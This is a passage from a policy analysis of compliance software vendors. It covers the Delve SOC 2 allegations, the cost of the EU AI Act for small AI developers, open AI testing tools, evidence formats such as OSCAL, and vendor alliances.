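Thoropass, a New York company formerly called Laika, goes further by pairing its platform with its own audit firm, so a customer can buy the preparation and the audit together. As with a compliance suite, the auditors already know where the evidence is, and there is less arguing about formats. However, the auditors' work comes largely from the sales of an affiliated company that wants satisfied customers. The Sarbanes-Oxley ban on auditors designing the systems they audit covers companies' financial audits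 but not SOC 2 reports, which are subject to the AICPA's independence rules. Thoropass's arrangement may be better than a referral in one respect, because the buyer can see the connection.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve was a fast-growing platform that promised to get companies through SOC 2 in days. In late December 2025, hundreds of its customers received an anonymous email saying that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential reports had become public, and that the reports were fraudulent. In *Delve*, a long account published in March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) accuses the company of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for accounting firms, which then signed them without proper checks.

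WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* makes the claim that spread most widely, that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. The original post reported a narrower finding, that 493 of the 494 files contained one particular sentence about software that scans devices for threats. A shared sentence is weak evidence of fraud, because any platform with standard templates will produce reports that share sentences.

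Other details in the post would be much more serious if they are accurate. The leaked files included 259 Type II reports, all of which allegedly contained the same conclusions about four controls. One conclusion was that the auditor couldn't test how the company deleted former customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. If each company independently had a 99% chance of keeping every customer, which seems generous, the chance of all 259 doing so would be about 7%. At 95%, it would be less than one in 500,000. The post also says that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the company being audited had filled in a description of its business.

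The writer claims to work for a former Delve customer and to have compared notes with other customers. Anonymity protects a whistleblower, but it makes it hard to judge the writer's motives or rule out a competitor's involvement. By the writer's own account, their company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet about them while trying to win sales. The post links to the leaked files, so other people can check its counts, but they can't easily check where the files came from or what auditors did after the drafts were produced.

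Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the accusations in December. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that he confirmed the leak but told customers there was "no impact to the validity" of their reports. In his email to customers, which deepdelver's post reproduces, he called the claims falsified, blamed human error for the exposed document and described the linked files as drafts. According to the post, Delve also said that no two of its audit reports were the same.

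WeMoral says a class action followed, but no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegations. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software, says Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, reportedly asked Delve to leave its startup programme. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications were flawed, liability may fall on the Delve customers that relied on them.

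The post also describes how buyers treat SOC 2 reports, which is useful evidence whether or not Delve did anything wrong. In the writer's experience, quite a few large companies ticked a box without looking at the report. Others asked for the evidence behind it, including a penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. The writer's company had never had one and lost several deals. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that premise 3 holds for some buyers and fails for others, and that a weak report can cost a company sales to the stricter ones.

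The writer's company was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 but ended up paying $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. The low price might have been a warning, since it left at most $30 an hour for the testers.

### How the accountants responded

The AICPA's magazine warned about "fast and easy" reports in February, before the allegations became widely known. The main criticism was that platforms were pushing accountants to tick boxes instead of thinking about each company's risks. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that some firms' reports were "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, said the platforms were trying to dictate how accountants conduct examinations without understanding the professional standards.

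The accountants in the article have a commercial interest, since their firms lose business to cheaper competitors. The platforms reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. But the article sensibly advises buyers to check the audit firm's size, capacity and peer review results, and to ask how it picks its samples and stays independent.

The February article warned that a platform could compromise an accountant's independence by promising customers a favourable result, and that accountants can be liable for false claims others make on their behalf. On 6 April the magazine published a follow-up on the ethical risks of working with tool providers.

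In May the AICPA turned to peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A template can look careful until someone compares it with another one. If a firm seems risky, reviewers may now compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests in about five engagements from different partners. If these are identical because the firm didn't respond to each client's risks, the work doesn't meet professional standards, and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay for outside reviews. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also treats the number of hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor.

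From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. The results aren't known yet. Comparing files is a good remedy for copied audits and probably the part most worth borrowing for AI. If one firm had approved fifty hiring tools, a reviewer could check whether the firm had ever questioned the two-point margin. Comparing files does much less about referrals, because a firm could tailor every report and still depend on one platform for most of its income.

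### Whether customers moved to larger platforms

A scandal at a small platform could easily help the large ones. Customers who can't judge the quality of an audit may choose a familiar name, and a company that has just had to explain its SOC 2 report to angry clients will probably want the safest-looking replacement. If many customers switched this way, fewer platforms would set the standard policies and recommend the auditors.

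No known data show whether it did. The writer's company stopped relying on Delve, but no one has a reliable count of how many other companies left or where they went. Vanta's federal certification came four months after the post, but the timing fits the FedRAMP pilot's schedule just as well. Customers could also have moved to another small platform, or hired an accountant first and used whatever tool the accountant preferred.

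It would take fairly little work to check whether the Delve scandal pushed customers toward the largest platforms. Many software companies publish a page that names their security certifications, and some of these pages also name the platform and the auditor. A researcher could record the platform and auditor for Delve's customers before March 2026 and again a year later, and do the same for customers of other small platforms. If Delve's customers moved to the largest platforms much more often than the others did, the scandal probably contributed. The auditor records would also be useful, because a customer that moves to a bigger platform and accepts its recommended auditor has kept much of the same arrangement.

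## What smaller AI developers gain and lose

A compliance suite can help a small company enter a market that regulation has made expensive. But once the company relies on the suite, the vendor has some power over what the company pays and how it tests its product. Whether small developers benefit overall depends on how much they save at first and how much of that the vendor can later take back.

### How a saving can turn into dependence

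As an illustration, suppose that complying with the EU AI Act costs a company €100,000 a year, whatever its size. That is 10% of revenue for the CV-screening company if it earns €1 million, and 0.1% for a competitor that earns €100 million. If a suite halves the cost, the screening company saves 5% of its revenue and the competitor saves 0.05%.

The saving could determine whether a small company is viable. If companies in this market have a 10% profit margin before compliance costs, they need €1 million in revenue to break even without the suite, but only €500,000 with it.

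After two years, leaving the suite would cost the screening company €30,000, mostly for moving records and rebuilding tests. The table shows how far the vendor could raise its yearly price before the company would leave.

| The company's best alternative | If it looks one year ahead | If it looks five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good suite at the old price | €30,000 | €6,000 |
| Doing the work by hand | €80,000 | €56,000 |

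In the first row, the company compares the price rise with the cost of moving, counted either all at once or spread over five years. In the second row, it would also lose the suite's saving of €50,000 a year if it moved.

With a rival suite available, the screening company's compliance costs could therefore rise from €50,000 to €80,000. A company would then need €800,000 in revenue to break even, so some companies that entered the market because the suite was cheap would start losing money.

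Without a rival suite, costs could reach €130,000. A company that looked only one year ahead would save €50,000 in the first year and lose €30,000 in each year after that. By the end of the third year, it would be worse off than if it had never bought the suite.

These are upper limits, because a vendor that wants new customers has a reputation to protect, and a rival may offer to pay the moving costs. The screening company could also ask for a cap on price rises before it signs, when switching to another vendor would cost it nothing, but a large vendor may not bother to rewrite its contract for a company of ten people.

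The vendor can also create problems for the company without raising its price. If the vendor changes how it calculates the layout result, the company faces the same break in its test history that users of OpenAI's Evals did.

### What the EU AI Act costs

Most of the Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so the real costs are unknown. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) states that there are "no reliable calculations". It repeats the Commission's 2021 estimate of at most about €10,000 for a company that provides high-risk AI and already follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases.

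Other estimates are far higher, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what a company already has. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that led the study behind the Commission's 2021 assessment, estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, affiliated with ITIF, used the study to claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product and that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025.

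CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) disputes both figures. The €30 billion seems to come from applying the study's highest cost estimate, 17% of spending on an AI system, to all AI investment. CEPS assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, which alone would reduce the total to about €3 billion. The 17% also applies only to companies that do none of the required work already, and many would check their system's accuracy even without a law. The €400,000 was probably the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system plus a year's maintenance, and only a company without such a system would pay the full amount.

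Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, defended counting that system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff had left it out on the grounds that most companies that make AI already have one. That may be true of medical-device makers, but it is much less plausible for a ten-person software company. So Mueller has a point about start-ups, even though the €30 billion figure looks badly exaggerated.

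Several later estimates rely on the disputed study, so they don't independently confirm its figures. Intellera (2022) based its estimate for small and medium-sized companies on the study, and warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple them. *Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance*, a guide from the software company SoftwareSeni, also uses CEPS's cost range for a quality management system.

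The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article critical of the Act, cites a German AI Association study that puts costs at €300,000 a year for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. The association represents companies that would benefit from lighter rules. The certification cost wouldn't apply to the screening company, which can assess its own product.

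Late standards could raise costs further. The Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. Of those that answered a question about missing standards, 20% expected their costs to rise by at least 80%, about 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission reports an average rise of 34%, but the answers produce that average only if companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no rise. Without them, the average is about 57%. The percentages also imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question, so neither average is very reliable.

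### What a suite can save

SoftwareSeni's rough guess is that compliance software costs €10,000 to €25,000 a year. The other yearly costs in the same budget, for quality management, documentation, monitoring and legal advice, come to between €146,000 and €216,000. Software is a small part of the total, so a suite could halve the total only by replacing a lot of work by staff and lawyers. A price rise of €30,000 would more than double the cost of the software, and customers would notice. Smaller rises every year seem more likely.

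A suite might help smaller developers most with uncertainty about the Act. When the Commission asked a panel of small and medium-sized companies about their difficulties with the Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, 18% named access to standards, guidance or other compliance tools, and only 12% named a lack of resources. A suite's questionnaire addresses that uncertainty, although a regulator doesn't have to agree with the result.

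Free public guidance can replace some of the help that vendors sell. In the survey of early adopters, 72% chose a central platform for guidance and compliance tools as the most helpful thing the Commission could provide, and the Commission has since launched one. If it works well, companies will have less reason to pay a vendor to interpret the law.

These surveys concern the law and don't measure how many sales small companies lose because they lack a certificate the customer wants. The anonymous Delve customer who lost several deals for lack of a penetration test shows that such losses happen. A useful survey would ask small sellers what evidence their last ten prospective customers requested, and ask the customers who chose another seller why they did.

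### What EU law does for small companies

In July 2026, the European Union extended several of the Act's concessions for small companies. The change to quality management is probably the most valuable for the screening company. Originally, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, could use a simplified system, so a company with exactly ten did not qualify. Now all small and medium-sized companies can use one, unless they have "partner" or "linked" enterprises. A start-up partly owned by a larger company could be excluded. The Commission still has to write guidelines on which parts a company may simplify, and the safety requirements themselves remain the same.

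Small companies can also use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and outside certifiers must accept it. The 2026 law extends this option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized business. The Commission estimated that the extension would save each small mid-cap about €2,000 per high-risk system.

The Act also lowers certification fees for small companies, but the limit on fines matters more to the screening company. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. Small mid-caps now get the lower limit for these breaches too. With €1 million in revenue, the screening company would risk a fine of at most €30,000, less than a third of the yearly cost of compliance by hand in the example. It probably has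 more to fear from an order to withdraw its product, or from customers who refuse to buy without evidence.

Another change gives small developers some leverage over large suppliers. The Act requires a company that supplies an AI model or tool for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will provide. The 2026 law lets authorities fine suppliers that break this duty. The screening company could use the duty to get test information from the developer of its language model. The duty might also cover a suite's live monitor, if the monitor counts as part of the ranking system, but is less likely to cover a separate records tool.

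Regulatory sandboxes will probably help only a few companies. Each member state must have one running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned and only four months before the rules apply to hiring tools. Ahern points out that a sandbox can't relax the rules, takes a lot of staff time to run and directly helps only its participants. Advice centres can reach far more small companies. The EU-level sandbox that the 2026 law allows gives small companies priority, but it covers only systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. That excludes the screening company, which uses someone else's model.

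One part of the law favours companies that are already selling. If the screening company puts its product on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once it significantly changes the design. A competitor that launches on or after that date has to comply immediately. AI products change often, so the advantage may not last long, but it makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market whether or not vendors bundle their compliance tools.

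Opinions differ on how much the 2026 changes will save. The German AI Association (2026) welcomed the proposal as a necessary correction to disproportionate burdens. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's estimates overly simplistic and one-sided. The criticism seems fair for the AI part. The Commission expected savings of about €297 million to €433 million a year, of which €223 million came from ending companies' duty to train their staff in AI. The final law kept a weaker version of that duty, so some of those savings won't happen.

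### What happened to vendors after the GDPR

Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers better data on whether regulation concentrates a market. Regulators began enforcing this EU privacy law on 25 May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used in 2018. The study's software visited each site repeatedly, appearing as a user in France, and recorded connections to companies that supplied advertising, hosting, audience measurement and other services.

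| Change from before enforcement | After one week | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors. If a site drops the two least familiar of its ten vendors, Google and Facebook gain share without winning any new business. The increase didn't depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that it came from the websites' choices rather than their visitors'.

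The first week's results are the most reliable, because web vendor use had been growing for years and there was no clean comparison group for judging later changes. Johnson and colleagues also had no price data. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version published in Management Science, gives the same main figures.

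The study is good evidence that a law can concentrate a market for a while, but only weak evidence about AI compliance suites. It supports the idea that nervous buyers choose familiar suppliers, which could easily happen with suites too. But the GDPR discouraged companies from sharing personal data, so a website could reduce its risk by dropping vendors, while the AI Act requires testing and records, which gives companies a reason to buy more tools. The closest equivalent to a suite vendor is a vendor of privacy tools, and use of those tools more than doubled. The 17% covers web vendors as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the privacy-tool market became more concentrated. The study also didn't test bundling.

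### Products that the tests don't fit

A small company may get much less from a suite if its product is unusual. Suppose a competitor of the screening company ranks CVs written in Basque, but the suite's layout test uses 200 CVs in English. The competitor could pass even though nobody had tested its product in Basque. It could also fail a test unfairly, for example if the suite used a language model to judge the software's comments and that model was bad at Basque.

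The vendor has little reason to fix this. If a new set of test CVs costs €40,000 to prepare, that is €20 each spread across 2,000 English-language customers but €8,000 each across five Basque-language ones. A specialist might do the work for those five, but the results would be much less useful if the suite didn't accept outside tests.

An unusual design can cause similar trouble. Some ranking software might compare candidates in pairs without scoring them out of a hundred, so a two-point margin could not be applied. The developer could invent scores to meet the suite's requirements, or switch to a more conventional design that fits the test but ranks people less well.

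Suppose half of the suite's €50,000 saving in the earlier example comes from its ready-made tests. The Basque company can't use them, so it pays €75,000 a year while its English-language competitors pay €50,000. It is still better off than it would be without a suite, but it now has a cost disadvantage of 2.5% of revenue that it didn't have when everyone did the work by hand. Letting customers add their own tests to the standard report would reduce this gap if employers and auditors accepted the results.

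### Which costs come from the law and which from bundling

Small developers may blame a suite for costs that the law would impose anyway, or credit bundling with savings that any decent software would provide. The right comparison is between the suite and the same functions sold separately.

Suppose separate tools from specialists would cut the screening company's costs from €100,000 to €60,000, and a suite would cut them to €50,000. Bundling then accounts for only €10,000 of the suite's €50,000 saving. If the vendor later raises its price by €30,000, the company's costs rise to €80,000. It still spends €20,000 less than it would doing the work by hand, but bundling has left it spending €20,000 more than if it had bought separate tools from the start.

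The two burdens also affect each other. If simpler rules cut the cost of compliance by hand from €100,000 to €70,000, a company with no other software option would leave its suite after a price rise of €50,000 instead of €80,000. Simplifying the law can therefore limit what a vendor charges, even for companies that never stop using the suite. This protects a company less if its customers insist on that suite's report, because doing the work by hand would not be a real alternative.

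## Whether open tools keep the choice of practice open

A company that dislikes a suite's tests, or can't afford the suite, can download a free testing tool instead. The vendor then no longer decides the two-point margin for CV layouts, because anyone can change it in the file. Whether this limits vendors' power in practice depends on which parts of the tool are open and whether anyone else accepts its results.

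### Four things that can be open

Source code is open if anyone may read, use and change it. Test content is open if anyone may do the same with the CVs, attacks and pass marks that the program uses. An evidence format is open if somebody has published the layout of the results and logs, so that other tools can read them. Decisions about a project are open if people outside the organisation that runs it have a say in what the next version includes.

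The table covers five well-known tools. The licences and release dates of the first four come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The index doesn't cover the fifth tool, AI Verify, which AI Act Directory's *AI Governance Platforms* lists as a free, open-source testing toolkit.

| Tool | Who maintains it and decides what goes in | Code licence | Latest release as of 9 November 2026 | Test content | Results format |
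|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | MIT | 7 November | Public collection, plus the user's own tests | Its own |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 16 October | Public attacks that come with the tool | Its own |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 4 September | Public attacks, plus the user's own scripts | Its own |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 25 October | The user's own tests, plus generated attacks | Its own |
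| AI Verify | A foundation that Singapore's government set up | Apache 2.0 | Not in the index | Public tests and checklists | Its own |

All five tools have open code, and much of their test content is public. But they don't use a common results format, and outsiders can suggest a stricter default but can't make a maintainer adopt it. None of the maintainers is known to publish a budget for its tool, though each presumably pays most of the people who work on it.

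Open tools can also limit free use. Promptfoo's free edition covers up to 10,000 probes, or individual test attacks, a month. If the CV-screening company ran 500 attacks on each new version of its software, it could test 20 versions a month before paying. The licence lets anyone edit the code, so the cap presumably depends on something OpenAI hosts, which a copy of the code wouldn't include.

### What the screening company gets for free

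An Inspect test has three main parts: a set of samples, a "solver" that gets answers from the system, and a "scorer" that marks them. For the layout test, the samples would be 200 CVs, each in two layouts. The solver would send both versions to the ranking software, and the scorer would check whether their scores were within two points of each other. Inspect would then save a log of every answer and mark. An employer with the same file and access to the software could repeat the test with a one-point margin.

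The company would still have to do a lot itself, including hosting the tool safely, which isn't always simple. Agent Security Index warns users not to put the web version of A.I.G, an open tool from the Chinese company Tencent, on the public internet, because it has no login. Inspect is free, but if it took 15 working days a year to set up and maintain, at €400 a day, that time would cost €6,000 a year. SoftwareSeni's rough guess for compliance software starts at €10,000, but that would usually include records as well as tests.

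A company that uses an open tool has no guaranteed support if the tool breaks. It must also match the tool's results to clauses of the EU AI Act on its own, and it has no signed opinion to show an employer. If the tool misses a serious fault, the company may have nobody to sue, because the MIT and Apache licences provide the software "as is" and disclaim liability. Europe's revised product liability rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The liability disadvantage may be smaller than it looks, since suite vendors commonly cap their own liability in their contracts.

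### Whether anyone accepts the results

No auditor, regulator or large buyer is known to have published a policy of accepting results from these tools as evidence of compliance. The nearest documented case is the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that uses Inspect for its own tests of advanced models. The institute therefore trusts the tool enough to base its own findings on it, but that is different from accepting results that a company has produced about itself.

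Agent Security Index advises buyers to check whether a tool's results map to a framework their auditors know, such as the lists of common AI weaknesses from OWASP, a security non-profit. If that's good advice, auditors care more about the framework than about whether the tool is free. An auditor would probably accept an Inspect log as evidence if the client can show where the numbers came from, much as an accountant would accept a client's spreadsheet. This would be easy to check by asking the firms that certify companies against AIUC-1 which tools' results they have accepted and rejected.

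### How much protection a copy gives

The case for open tools as a check on vendors is that users can inspect, change and copy them. If OpenAI deleted an attack from Promptfoo because it worked too well on OpenAI's models, the deletion would appear in the project's public history, and anyone could restore the attack in their own copy. A suite vendor that did the same in a closed product would leave no public trace. Inspection works less well against neglect, because the history would contain no record of an attack that OpenAI never added.

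Large companies maintain several of the most popular tools. The ten open tools in Agent Security Index had about 65,300 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub, where developers share code. Four tools from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Tencent and Microsoft had about 49,200 of those, or three-quarters. Stars measure interest better than use, but a developer looking for a free tool will most likely come across one from a large AI or cloud company.

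It's also much easier to copy code than to keep it useful, because new attacks keep appearing and somebody has to add them to the tools. Developers changed six of the ten tools in the week before 9 November, and a company or a government backs each of those six. Nobody had changed promptmap, a scanner for hidden instructions, since December 2025. Anyone could copy it and continue the work, but apparently few people want to do that for free.

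Copies do succeed when organisations pay for them. In 2023, the software company HashiCorp restricted the licence of Terraform, a popular tool for managing servers. Companies whose businesses depended on Terraform launched a copy, OpenTofu, and paid developers to work on it. If OpenAI neglected Promptfoo, rival AI developers and testing firms might well do the same. But an employer that recognised the name Promptfoo would have to learn to trust the copy.

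Companies can also use free tools to advertise paid ones. Giskard, another of the ten, combines an open testing library with a commercial platform. This arrangement is often fair, since paying customers fund something everybody can use. It becomes a problem if the free version lacks something buyers have come to expect, such as a report in a familiar format.

Open tools matter more as independent commercial ones disappear. Agent Security Index lists six commercial platforms, and other companies have bought or agreed to buy three of them. The buyers are Zscaler (SPLX), Anaconda (Enkrypt AI) and CrowdStrike (Dreadnode). If CrowdStrike's purchase of Zscaler also goes through, CrowdStrike will own two of the six.

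### Moving one test result

Suppose the screening company wants to move one result to another tool. CV 37 scored 71 in a plain layout and 68 in two columns, so the pair fell outside the margin. A manager approved the release anyway because 95.5% of the 200 pairs passed.

| What has to move | For CV 37 | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Both versions of the CV | Nobody can repeat the test |
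| Model version | The language model, its instructions and the code that reads CVs | A new score could reflect a new model or a new tool |
| Scoring rule | A two-point margin, with at least 95% of pairs inside it | "Fail" has no clear meaning |
| Logs | The scores of 71 and 68, the time and the testing tool's version | An auditor sees a verdict without the evidence |
| Reviewer decisions | The manager's approval and the reason for it | The company seems to have ignored the failure |

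The reviewer's decision is probably the easiest of these to lose, because it may exist only as a comment in the old suite. OpenAI's guide to leaving Evals doesn't explain how to transfer approvals, and the features for reviewing test data stay on OpenAI's platform.

Even a complete transfer has limits. If CV 37 belongs to a real applicant, privacy law may restrict who can receive it, so invented CVs are easier to move. If the AI developer has withdrawn the old language model, the company can show what happened in the test but can't run it again.

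### OSCAL, a common format that few companies chose

Security compliance already has a set of file formats for moving this kind of record, NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). According to FedRAMP, OSCAL covers catalogues of controls, baselines (the controls that a class of system needs), security plans, and assessment plans and results.

For instance, the catalogue file defines SI-2, the control for repairing flaws. The screening company's plan uses that code to record that the company updates its own ranking software, and the results file uses it to record what the assessor found. Another vendor's product can import all three files and match the finding to the control without anyone retyping it. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025), a draft paper for NIST, argues that paper documents, manual assessments and proprietary tools limit the portability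 of security data.

For years, almost nobody used OSCAL for FedRAMP. FedRAMP says work on the format began in 2016, while the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) says 2018. The first full version came out in 2021, and the first submissions arrived in 2022. In 2025, FedRAMP handled more than 100 approvals under its traditional process without receiving any OSCAL submissions, and no formal participant in the first 20x pilot used OSCAL.

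FedRAMP's explanation is that industry usually adopts things that reduce cost and complexity, which suggests that companies didn't think OSCAL would. But FedRAMP was also an unreliable customer. According to the OSCAL Foundation's timeline, it made a "fresh start" with OSCAL in 2024 and shut it down in 2025, so a vendor that had spent six months building an OSCAL export would have had good reason to regret it.

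FedRAMP has since moved towards a requirement. Most public comments on its proposal for machine-readable files expressed deep concern about the complexity, and almost all asked for more time, so FedRAMP decided to phase in the change over two years. Knox Systems' *What Is OSCAL?*, a vendor's guide, reports that the rules published in June 2026 name OSCAL as the primary format for the traditional process. If use of OSCAL rises sharply by 2028, that will be good evidence that a common format needs a large recipient to require it, as HMRC did with its tax interface.

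### Formats for AI evidence

An OSCAL file could record that the screening company ran a layout test and link to the report. But OSCAL doesn't define how to express a pair of CVs, a margin or a language model's version, so two vendors that both export OSCAL files might still be unable to compare their layout results.

The closest known equivalent for AI is the Appia Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced it in June. Appia plans public specifications with testing criteria and evaluation guidelines. Under what it calls "evidence pass-through", an AI developer would show that its model meets certain modules, and companies that build on the model could reuse the evidence. This is much like control inheritance in cloud security. The screening company would still have to run its own layout test.

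Appia's 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the compliance-software company Naaia, the testing company Nemko and Armilla AI, which works in insurance. Their involvement is useful because insurers and testers will use the results. But Appia would write criteria as well as a file format. If buyers accept the criteria, Appia's members will have a large influence on what counts as adequate, and premise 3 could come true through a non-profit even if no vendor dominates the market.

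AI Act Directory also lists a proposal for "compliance receipts", records with a digital signature that would reveal later changes, such as raising CV 37's score from 68 to 70. The directory calls the proposal a standard from the IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, but its file name begins with "draft-marques", which follows the IETF's pattern for one person's proposal.

### Who governs the vendors' alliances

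Vendors have also begun to agree on ways for their products to work together. The most relevant example for suites is the Blueprint Alliance, which Okta, a vendor of login management software, announced in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *New Industry Alliance to Work Toward Common Security Model for AI Agents* (2026), the 12 founding members include AWS, Google Cloud, CrowdStrike, Salesforce and ServiceNow. They want to give companies a consistent way to find their AI agents, limit what the agents can access, monitor them and stop them when something goes wrong. The members plan to test their products together using existing open standards.

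If this works, a customer could use one company's monitor with another's access controls, which would weaken premise 2. But it wouldn't help the screening company move its layout test, because the architecture covers security and not the quality of a CV score.

The alliance grew out of a framework that Okta (2026) published in March, when it told customers they could implement the framework with a new product, Okta for AI Agents. *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance* (Gayton, 2026) quotes Charlotte Wylie, Okta's deputy chief security officer, who said at the company's conference that the members wanted to show customers "how to use the technology that we all offer". That is a reasonable aim, but an architecture designed around the members' products could easily suit the members better than it suits a specialist outside the group.

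The alliance has no known public voting rules, so it's unclear who would settle a dispute between Okta and a smaller member. GE Appliances and the charity World Central Kitchen represent customers, but as advisers, not founding members. The vendors may also be less independent than they appear. CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Zscaler, and Google agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz, so the 12 vendors could soon belong to ten owners.

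Other alliances overlap with this one. ServiceNow has formed its own group of 11 members, including AWS and OpenAI, according to Frontier's *ServiceNow’s AI Alliance Makes Governance a Control-Plane Decision* (2026). CrowdStrike also belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that this coalition is drafting a framework that would require participants to disclose certain incidents involving AI agents and keep detailed records of them. Common incident records would help anyone comparing products, though the companies would be reporting on themselves.

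The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September. A neutral host makes it harder for one company to take over a project, but doesn't give everyone an equal say. At the Agentic AI Foundation, which also works with the Linux Foundation, the committee that reviews proposals for new projects has one representative from each of the eight top-tier (Platinum) members. A ten-person company could read everything such a committee publishes but have no vote on the proposals it reviews.

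### What governments could do

**Data export requirements** would help customers leave. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, already requires cloud services to let customers take their data elsewhere, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. A suite that runs online would probably count as a cloud service. But the Act exempts some of the vendor's own material, so the screening company might get its scores but not the vendor's 200 test CVs.

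There is decent evidence that portability lowers prices. From 1993, American businesses could keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone company. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T reduced its margins on contracts that included toll-free services, compared with contracts that didn't. But unlike a phone number, which works the same way on any network, a test history is useful only if the next tool can read it. A requirement to export test histories, without a common format, could leave a company with files that no other vendor's software can open. In Burnat and Davidson's model, portability reduces harm but leaves most of it in place.

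Public funding can keep a tool maintained without a vendor's help, as it has with Inspect. But governments choose their own priorities. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias, so the institute is unlikely to prioritize a fairness test for hiring software. Governments can also change their minds, as FedRAMP has more than once about OSCAL. A grant that guaranteed several years of maintenance would probably do more good than a larger one for building something new.

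Public test sets would do the most to counter premise 3, because somebody other than a vendor would choose the test. NIST has done this with face recognition for many years. It runs companies' software on images the companies haven't seen and publishes the results by name, so buyers can compare products on a measure that no seller designed. In 2019 it reported that many of the programs made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others.

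A public body could do something similar with hiring software by keeping a secret set of CVs and publishing how much each product's scores changed when a CV's layout changed. It would have to replace some of the CVs regularly, since developers could adjust their products to any that leaked. It wouldn't need to choose a pass mark at first, because if the screening company's scores typically changed by two points and its competitors' by half a point, employers could see that a two-point margin was lenient.
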